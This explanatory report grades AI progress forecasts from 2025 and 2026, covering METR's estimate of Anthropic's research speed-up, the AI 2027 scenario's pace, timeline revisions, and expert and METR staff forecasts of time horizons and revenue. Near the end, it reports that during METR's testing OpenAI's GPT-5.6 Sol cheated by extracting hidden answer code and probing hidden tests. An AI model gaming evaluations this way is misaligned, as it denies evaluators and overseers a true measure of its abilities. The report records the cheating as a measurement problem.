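METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. Its conclusion is somewhat more persuasive because the team changed its mind after seeing the evidence.

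Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's best guess is a factor of 2, which is an increase of 100% rather than 15% to 30%. METR attributes a fifth of that increase to other causes, but the remaining 80% is still about three to five times what he expected. The top of his range is also the bottom of METR's, so if the true factor is 1.3, his forecast was only slightly off.

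thezvi was surprised mainly by other people's surprise. Anthropic had published its figure of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, and leaders of AI companies had been warning for some time that progress was speeding up. Anyone who accepted that figure had a much shorter distance to move in November, from "at least 1.5" to "about 2". It is harder to fault forecasters who discounted it, because it was the company's own and they had no way to check it.

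### Models that the public cannot see

The acceleration is much less visible in Anthropic's released models. thezvi concedes that, based on those alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Epoch AI's public index also shows a fairly steady pace for the industry's best models since late 2024. The case for a lasting change at Anthropic depends heavily on models known only by codenames. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. Anthropic had released none of them when METR published.

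METR put these models on the same timeline as the others by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access. An outsider who uses release dates sees an acceleration late. Suppose a developer's best model improves by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, and the public gets each model four months after the staff do. Over the next 12 months, the public sees four months of progress at the old rate and eight at the new one, a gain of 16 points, so the measured speed-up is 1.6 times instead of 1.9. If the developer starts holding back its newest models for longer, the speed-up measured from release dates is even smaller.

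Forecasters therefore need to specify whether unreleased models count. They can use release dates to forecast what customers will be able to do, but not how fast AI is improving AI research, because a company can use a model to help build its successor for months before anyone outside the company hears of it.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its threshold. Outsiders can judge its claim about the threshold only if Anthropic reports AI's share of the speed-up separately from the total and explains how it estimated that share.

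## The AI 2027 scenario and its grading

In April 2025, five forecasters outside the AI companies published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story of the next three years with dates and numbers that readers could check. The forecasters wrote that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and had tried to be as concrete as possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded a research group, the AI Futures Project, to produce the scenario. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first in a forecasting program run by the policy institute RAND, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by another co-author, Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

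### What the authors predicted for agents

In the scenario's mid-2025, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. Few people use them regularly, because they are unreliable and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Specialized agents for coding and research get less public attention but begin to transform those professions, sometimes saving hours or days of work.

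*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) judged this part largely correct. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and the product struggled to attract widespread use. The paper counted one detail as wrong, because programmers did not give agents many instructions through Slack or Teams. The scenario described 2025 much better than Altman or Weil had, because it separated office chores from programming. It was also written a few months later, after the release of Operator and Claude Code.

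*AI 2027* predicted that in early 2026 coding agents would speed up research at OpenBrain, a fictional leading developer, and that in mid-2026 China's government would merge the country's AI projects and give priority to acquiring computing power. Its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), called the section on coding "very on-point" and the one on China "more of a miss". The scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, during 2027.

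### The scenario and the authors' medians

The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, though many readers took it for their central forecast. A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and it can differ from her mode by years. Suppose she gives 10% to 2026, 22% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 8% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is in 2029, when the total passes 50%.

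In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" case. Lifland was more cautious, with a median of 2030 for a "superhuman coder" and an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). If such a system arrives in 2029, the scenario will have been two years too early and Lifland's median one year too late.

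Press reports have also mixed up milestones. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gives 2029 to 2032 as the authors' new dates for artificial general intelligence. Those years match the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland had held for automated coding, which should come before general intelligence. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes The Guardian and other newspapers for substantial errors. The LessWrong copy of that post explains that several had assumed the default forecast on the project's website was Kokotajlo's, when it used Lifland's settings.

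### How the pace multiplier works

To grade the scenario's numbers, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace multiplier for each prediction. A value of 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. In its simplest form,

pace multiplier = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value).

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which models fix real software problems, shows why the starting value matters. The best score was 72% when AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 74.5%. The score therefore rose 2.5 points instead of 13, or 0.19 times the predicted pace. Dividing 74.5 by 85 gives 0.88, which overstates progress because it ignores the starting score. Respondents to a separate survey on AI progress in 2025 were also too optimistic about this benchmark.

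Another way to grade the valuation forecast is to compare times instead of amounts. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months, so progress was about 0.33 times as fast as forecast. Because the forecast period is so short, a single funding round could change this result substantially.

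| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Growing from an overestimated start | Behind pace |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

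### Why the total is 65% and could have been 84%

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Their averages over categories of predictions, such as benchmarks or revenue, were between 58% and 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

These totals differ because some categories contain more predictions than others. Suppose a scenario includes six predictions about computing power, all exactly on pace, and one each about benchmarks and research speed, both at 0.4 times the predicted pace. The average over the three categories is 0.6, while the average over the eight predictions is 0.85 and their median is 1. The six predictions about computing power are likely to succeed or fail together, so counting them separately gives computing power too much influence. Lifland and Kokotajlo also prefer the averages by category,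 although these depend on how the categories are drawn.

Neither method weights predictions by importance. Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects measures with little direct connection to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data center construction. The amount by which AI speeds up research, or "uplift", had reached only 17% of what the authors had predicted for that point. One of the authors replied that leading AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. That is a fair answer to the objection about real-world use, but revenue doesn't measure how much AI helps researchers.

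The weak uplift score matters especially because the scenario's fast progress in 2027 comes from AI doing AI research. A world that matches the scenario on data centers but not on uplift could fall much further behind in the scenario's final year than you would expect from the 65% average. However, much of the uplift shortfall comes from the starting point. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed, and their estimate for the end of that year is about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

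### The two time-horizon curves

The time horizon has two scores because the authors had shared a mistaken graph, which showed METR's 80% horizon rising along a curve toward automated coding in 2027. Their forecasting model had produced neither that curve nor the one they had meant to draw. They later took a central trajectory from the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, and it rose more slowly than the published curve. Measured horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of that trajectory but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

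Both comparisons use the same actual growth, so the published curve must have risen about 1.58 times as fast as the model's trajectory (1.04 / 0.66). In the time the model's trajectory doubles twice, the published curve doubles 3.15 times and real horizons double 2.08 times. A one-hour horizon would therefore grow to 4 hours on the model's trajectory, almost 9 on the published curve and 4.2 in reality.

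The 1.04 is the better test of the model, but the 0.66 is a fairer grade for what the public was told, because readers in 2025 had only the mistaken curve to plan by. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that their newer model would have scored between the two if they had used it in April 2025.

Both scores also depend on benchmark tasks. Naam, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, argues that horizons are much shorter on real research work and that the gap with the scenario is widening. An 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's delegated tasks would be far behind even the slower curve. The forecast was about METR's measure, so these data don't change the grade, but they make a good grade weaker evidence for automated research.

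### The later revisions

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace at about 75%. The August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures one includes and how one combines them. The largest error was in a measure of how much the public thinks about AI. The survey the authors had chosen for it showed no progress.

The August figure is not directly comparable with February's. The authors had removed old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the large miss on SWE-bench Verified no longer counted. They had also split research uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models. Some of the increase may therefore come from the new scoring rather than faster progress.

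### Turning a pace into a date

A pace multiplier m converts to a date if one assumes that the pace stays the same:

new date = start date + (scenario date − start date) / m

The calculation counts from early April 2025, when AI 2027 came out. Its authors describe the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence as filling 2027, so the calculation puts automated coding at the start of January 2027, after 21 months, and superintelligence 12 months later, after 33. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, automated coding would take 32 months and superintelligence 51.

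| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 |

These dates agree with the authors' own. In February they wrote that a pace of 65% would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August they calculated that automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. The projected date is sensitive to when automated coding happens in the scenario, since placing it three months later there delays the projection by almost five months at a pace of 65%.

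But the authors did not adopt the late 2027 date, because they expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow. When they used their forecasting model to adjust for this, the takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their personal medians for automated coding were later still, at 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland, because they treated the scenario's pace as one source of evidence among several. In August, that evidence led Kokotajlo to move his forecast only one month earlier.

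The multiplier is also an average since April 2025, so it can hide a recent change. At 65%, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the scenario. At 75%, the 15 months to the end of June 2026 covered 11.3. If the two figures were comparable, the first half of 2026 would have covered 5.4 months of the scenario in six, a pace of 90%. Continuing at that pace would bring automated coding to about the end of May 2027 instead of August. The change in scoring rules makes this estimate unreliable, but if it is roughly right, extending the 75% average into the future assumes that progress will slow down.

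### Five sets of forecasts

The AI Futures Project now forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The 2025 milestone, the "superhuman coder", was similar but somewhat more demanding. In November 2026 the group switched its attention to a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

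| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for the "intelligence explosion" | 2030, for a superhuman coder | Starting point |
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model of how AI speeds up AI research |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | Little changed | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
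| November 2026 | 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher | 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher | METR's report on Anthropic |

The three middle rows are for an automated coder. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the median for full coding automation shifted by roughly three to five years in the winter, mostly because of better modeling rather than new evidence. Lifland's personal forecast moved less. The 2025 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 because he suspected that the model contained mistakes he had not found.

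AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that in April, new results from METR led Kokotajlo and Lifland to shorten their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time. Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland went to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. His judgment about one model therefore accounts for about a third of the total shift in his forecast, which was about a year and a half.

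The August update added a method that doesn't depend on a required time horizon. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028, close to his April median.

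Kokotajlo was surprised that this method, the time horizon and AI companies' revenue all gave almost the same answer, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authors chose many of the inputs by judgment. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before he set his own numbers.

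### The move to 2027

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's announcement that the intelligence explosion would come in 2027 "after all". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) confirm the change, and all of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

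They gave no new date for the automated coder in that announcement. A company that didn't need human researchers presumably wouldn't need human programmers either, so the forecast implies an automated coder by some time in 2027.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before was the biggest single reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which would put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Research uplift had been among the scenario's worst results in February. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

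The authors then estimated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The project's model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their own work | Mid-2028 |

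The methods share some of their evidence, much of it from Anthropic, so their agreement is only partly independent. The February date also moves later when the authors assume that AI was already speeding up progress 1.2 times in May, because that implies slower growth since then. They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the conclusion.

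### Responsive or unstable

Defenders of the AI Futures Project can point out that it gave reasons and numbers with each revision, and that it has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Lifland's original interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, and every median he has published since is well inside it. When a distribution is that wide, moderate evidence can move the median by a year or two without contradicting the earlier forecast. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty should shrink on average as data arrive, but could easily grow if progress turned out slower than expected. Forecasters should also change their minds when an event that their model gave less than a 4% chance appears to have happened.

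The sequence of revisions also gives critics grounds to question the forecasts. In the winter Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back by one or two years, mainly because they had rebuilt their model. By April their dates were almost where they had started. In August they said they felt somewhat more confident, and three months later Lifland brought a forecast forward by about three years. Anyone who had planned around one of these medians would have had to change those plans within months.

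In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks the November change in forecasts was in the right direction but worries that some people are taking it too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks forecasters should have made much of the change months earlier.

The April revision looks like an ordinary response to new METR measurements, which pointed toward faster growth. The winter revision is more troubling because it showed that the model's structure could affect the forecast more than nine months of data. A median such as "mid-2030" was therefore less precise than it sounded.

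The November revision depends on METR's estimate for a single company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only 1.24, barely above the 1.2 that the project's own calculation used for May, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. A reader who accepts the direction of the revision but is unsure of its size has good reason to stay closer to Zvi's probability than to the project's.

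## Forecasts by expert panels and evaluators

METR and other evaluators test agents but do not sell them, and most people on expert forecasting panels do not sell them either. Both groups have also made forecasts with target dates, mostly about benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue, which are easier to score than a claim that agents will join the workforce.

### The AI 2025 survey

In late 2024, the forecasting group Sage ran a survey called AI 2025 about the year ahead. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, to be 88%. The best model reached 81%, so it failed nearly 60% more problems than expected (19% rather than 12%). But respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, expecting about half the actual figure.

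Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, took the survey and made the same two mistakes. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, where OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. She expected the combined annualized revenue (December's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion.

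A low starting figure may explain part of the revenue miss. A friend who looked into it told Cotra that revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. She thinks she multiplied Sage's figure of $4.5 billion by a growth factor, which must have been about 3.8. The same factor applied to $6.4 billion gives $24 billion, which is 21% too low instead of 44%. If the other respondents reasoned the same way, starting from $6.4 billion would have cut their shortfall from about half to about 30%.

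### What evaluators expected of time horizons

Some researchers thought time horizons might grow much faster in 2025 than they did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research recalls "reasonably compelling arguments" for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August of that year. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. At the year's pace of one doubling every 135 days, closing that gap would take eight months. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than in earlier years, but that there had been no very large jumps.

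METR's staff answered an informal poll a few months later, when the longest published 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. They forecast the best horizon at the end of 2026, assuming that METR still reported something comparable. On average, they gave a 68% probability that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% probability that it would exceed 32 hours. Only 12 people answered the 16-hour question and 10 answered the 32-hour question, and about half of them were technical researchers.

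These answers can be converted into doubling times using the roughly 13 months between the poll and the end of 2026. The median below assumes that the staff's beliefs followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Staff's chance of exceeding it | Doublings needed | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 68% | 2.6 | 5.1 months |
| 22 hours | 50% | 3.0 | 4.3 months |
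| 32 hours | 29% | 3.6 | 3.6 months |

The staff expected a doubling time shorter than the well-known seven months, but gave less than a one in three chance that it would be 3.6 months or less.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year. At the time, the longest 50% horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the longest horizon reported by 31 December was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be too long for METR to measure accurately, which she took to mean more than about 40 hours.

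A simple extrapolation from 4 hours 49 minutes on the day she published shows how much depended on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Horizon on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days, METR's original estimate | 16 hours |
| 151 days, implied by Cotra's median | 24 hours |
| 131 days, METR's trend since 2023 | 31 hours |
| 89 days, METR's trend since 2024 | 74 hours |

Cotra started from the long-run trend and raised her median because growth might have sped up recently. METR published the 131-day and 89-day doubling times two weeks after her forecast. Even if she had had both, choosing one over the other would have changed her forecast by a factor of more than two.

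She also forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she expected the trend to continue almost unchanged. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, Epoch AI's later figure, it would be within a point or two of her forecast at the end of December. However, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

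Cotra's median forecast for the same three companies' combined annualized revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion. She gave a 20% chance that it would be less than $60 billion and a 20% chance that it would be more than $300 billion. She described the median as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. A fivefold increase would give about $150 billion.

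Cotra was about 80% confident that by the end of the year an AI would be able to organize a child's birthday party for 20 guests, including the invitations, food and decorations. She was about as confident that it would still be unable to organize a wedding for 100 guests, which involves finding a venue and negotiating with caterers and photographers. These tasks resemble the everyday chores Weil promised for 2025, but Cotra specified the number of guests and gave probabilities. She said that where nobody could test a task directly, she would rely on the judgment of friends who know the systems well.

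Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be nearly fully automated by the end of 2026. By this she meant that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This is much stricter than OpenAI's definition of a research intern, because humans would give no direction beyond broad goals.

### The February revision

On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In a second post on Planned Obsolescence that month, Cotra wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative". Her median forecast of 24 hours allowed for only one more doubling in the remaining ten months of the year.

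The 12-hour estimate alone would have been weak evidence, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. Cotra also looked at the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She also cited agents outside the suite that had written a web browser or a C compiler, which translates code into processor instructions. Such a job would take a person weeks or months, but the agents' results were imperfect and their instructions were unusually precise.

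She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026 on tasks like those in METR's suite. Reaching 100 hours from 12 takes a little over three doublings, or one every 3.4 months. She doubted that METR would be able to build enough long tasks to measure a horizon of that length.

She also questioned whether the time horizon would still mean much at that length. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and one that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces, some agents might act as managers, dividing a much larger project and handing out the parts. The horizon measured in one person's working time could then grow suddenly.

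Cotra expected this to work only partly. Splitting a six-month project into parts that people can complete without understanding the whole might take two months. Her colleague Tom suggested measuring a long task by the calendar time a large team needs to finish it. Suppose one programmer needs 1,000 hours to build a shop's website, but ten programmers working in parallel finish it in 150 hours each. The task would count as 1,000 hours on the present scale and 150 on Tom's. The two measures give nearly the same number for short tasks, so forecasters did not have to choose between them before 2026.

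In January, other forecasters thought her 10% probability for automated AI research was a little high. She kept it in February, saying it felt about right again. Agents still lacked research judgment and creativity, so she thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, but she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out for 2026.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

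The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of AI experts and experienced forecasters for predictions. Its median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to be about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. By May, a model had reached 3.1 hours.

The remaining gap was 0.13 doublings. At the slow historical pace of one doubling every seven months, the gap would have closed within a month, and the horizon would have reached about 6.7 hours by the end of December. The forecast was therefore almost certainly too low unless progress nearly stopped in May. The main reservation is that the 80% horizon is sensitive to the slope of METR's fitted curve.

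The panel was further off on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. It forecast a score of 14%, and the actual score was 33%. The odds of solving a problem were therefore three times the forecast odds (0.33/0.67 against 0.14/0.86). Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro were still far from perfect, unlike those on SWE-bench Verified, for which the AI 2025 respondents had forecast too high a score.

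### METR's November update

No one could score the forecasts of more than 16 hours until METR extended its task suite. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results for public models on an extended suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include some that are more open-ended and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks.

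The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes this to The Information and says task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, the result fits this well, because that pace, starting from Opus 4.5 in January, would give 44 hours at the end of December.

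The doubling time is more reliable than the 40-hour horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. METR treats each task's human time as known exactly, although it may come from a few attempts or from an estimate. In every variation of the reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, so an estimate of 3.6 months would stay between about 3.2 and 4.0 months. But a systematic error in human times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

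The two results are compatible, because multiplying every human time by the same number shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. But if METR's more skilled testers attempted the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length. Those tasks would look too short, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart indicates. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

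METR estimates a task's length by averaging only successful human attempts, so a person who gives up after ten hours does not raise the estimate. Taking failures into account raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn a 40-hour horizon into one of 51 to 59 hours.

Equal doublings of the time horizon also need not represent equal progress, because Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. Lee's figures put the horizon at 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled only every 6.3 months, even though most of the increase fell within that range. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled every 3.4 months, even though the increase was above that range, where longer tasks are harder. On these figures, the models' underlying improvement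 sped up even more than the doubling times suggest.

Cheating adds another source of error. In a June summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it added code to its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. Forecasting the longest "reported" horizon therefore partly means predicting how METR will treat such cases.

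METR does not test every model, so the longest time horizon it reports can be shorter than that of the best public model. The METR tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon.

### Tasks that require judgment

The November update also tested skills that matter for automating AI research and are hard to check automatically. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

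METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But in Faisal's summary, no model cleared the bar on work that depends on judgment. Both could be accurate if METR's bar for a competent design is lower than its staff's standard for one they would use, or if Faisal counts a borderline result as a failure.

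Nobody can calculate a doubling time from these ratings, because the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" is unknown. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long doubted that benchmark gains carry over to real work, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

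The results support Cotra's view that judgment would hold back full automation of AI research in 2026. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were also still supplying the most important ideas that autumn. The 90% probability she gave that people would still be needed at the end of the year therefore seems reasonable, though one outcome is little evidence of whether 80% or 97% would have been better.

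### How the forecasts did

The table treats METR's working week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours. METR measured that horizon on a different task suite from the one the forecasters knew, so the comparison is approximate. When METR (2026) last changed its suite, in January, the new horizons generally stayed within the old confidence intervals, but the tasks added then were much shorter than those added in November.

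| Forecast | Result so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | 81% | Too high |
| AI 2025 survey: AI companies' revenue in 2025 | About twice the forecast | Too low |
| METR staff: 68% chance of a horizon above 16 hours | About 40 hours | Happened |
| METR staff: 29% chance of a horizon above 32 hours | About 40 hours | Probably happened |
| Cotra, January: median of 24 hours | About 40 hours | Too low, near her 80th percentile |
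| Cotra, February: more than 100 hours | About 40 hours | Open, perhaps slightly too high |
| Cotra: 169 on the ECI | Pace of 14 points a year | Close, if the pace holds |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts: 80% horizon of 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May | Almost certainly too low |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel: 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro | 33% | Too low |

How accurate the forecasts of the longest horizons were depends on how long the tasks take humans, which is uncertain. If the true horizon is 17 hours, Cotra's January median was too high and METR's staff were right to doubt the figure of 32 hours. If it is 92 hours, her February guess looks very good. That guess also still has time to come true. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and if the trend continues, a model released at the end of December would have a horizon of about 85 hours.

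METR's staff were more familiar with the tasks than almost anyone, but their median forecast of 22 hours was no better than Cotra's. Their knowledge may have helped them more in predicting whether a measurement would exist at all. They put that chance at about 60%, and METR published its longer suite six weeks before the deadline.

Expert panels and evaluators made forecasts that were too low mainly for long or difficult programming tasks and for revenue. Some also underestimated how much AI would speed up research, as thezvi notes. Their clearest overestimates were on the established benchmarks in the AI 2025 survey, including SWE-bench Verified, where models were already solving most of the problems. Simply extending the trend worked well for the capabilities index, which averages over many benchmarks. There are few scorable forecasts about judgment and ordinary office work, so it is unclear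 whether independent forecasters are too optimistic or too cautious about the work most employees do.

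## Why the forecasts missed

Company leaders mostly expected too much of agents, while outside forecasters more often expected too little. The causes in the last column are judgments, and most cases have more than one cause.

| Statement | Due | Outcome | Error | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | True mainly of programming | Too high for office work | Skill at code did not carry over |
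| Weil: ChatGPT will fill out forms and book restaurants | End of 2025 | OpenAI shipped agents, but unreliable ones | Too high | Models use screens poorly, and errors compound |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | 8 to 12 months late at Anthropic, still unmet elsewhere | Too high | Slower adoption outside Anthropic, unclear wording |
| Meta's plan: agents let some teams shrink by up to 60% | November 2026 | Zuckerberg called off the second round of layoffs | Too high | Assumed acceleration, slow review and release |
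| OpenAI: an intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Announced on time | None by OpenAI's definition | OpenAI settled the definition late |
| Anthropic: AI has not yet doubled the speed of research | August 2026 | METR's best guess in October was about 2, mostly due to AI | None, or slightly too low | Cautious public wording |
| Greenblatt: AI speeds up AI progress 1.15 to 1.3 times | 2026 | Perhaps 1.7 times at Anthropic | Too low | Outsiders could not see the evidence |
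| AI 2027: the scenario's pace | End of 2025 | About 65% of that pace | Too high | Authors overestimated how much AI already helped researchers |
| AI 2025 survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 81% | Too high | Scores slow down near the maximum |
| AI 2025 survey: AI companies' revenue | End of 2025 | About twice the forecast | Too low | Low starting figure, fast growth |
| Cotra: longest 50% horizon of 24 hours | End of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Too low | Older, slower doubling time |
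| Forecasting Research Institute experts: 80% horizon of 3.4 hours | End of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May | Too low | Probably the same |

### Skill at programming did not carry over

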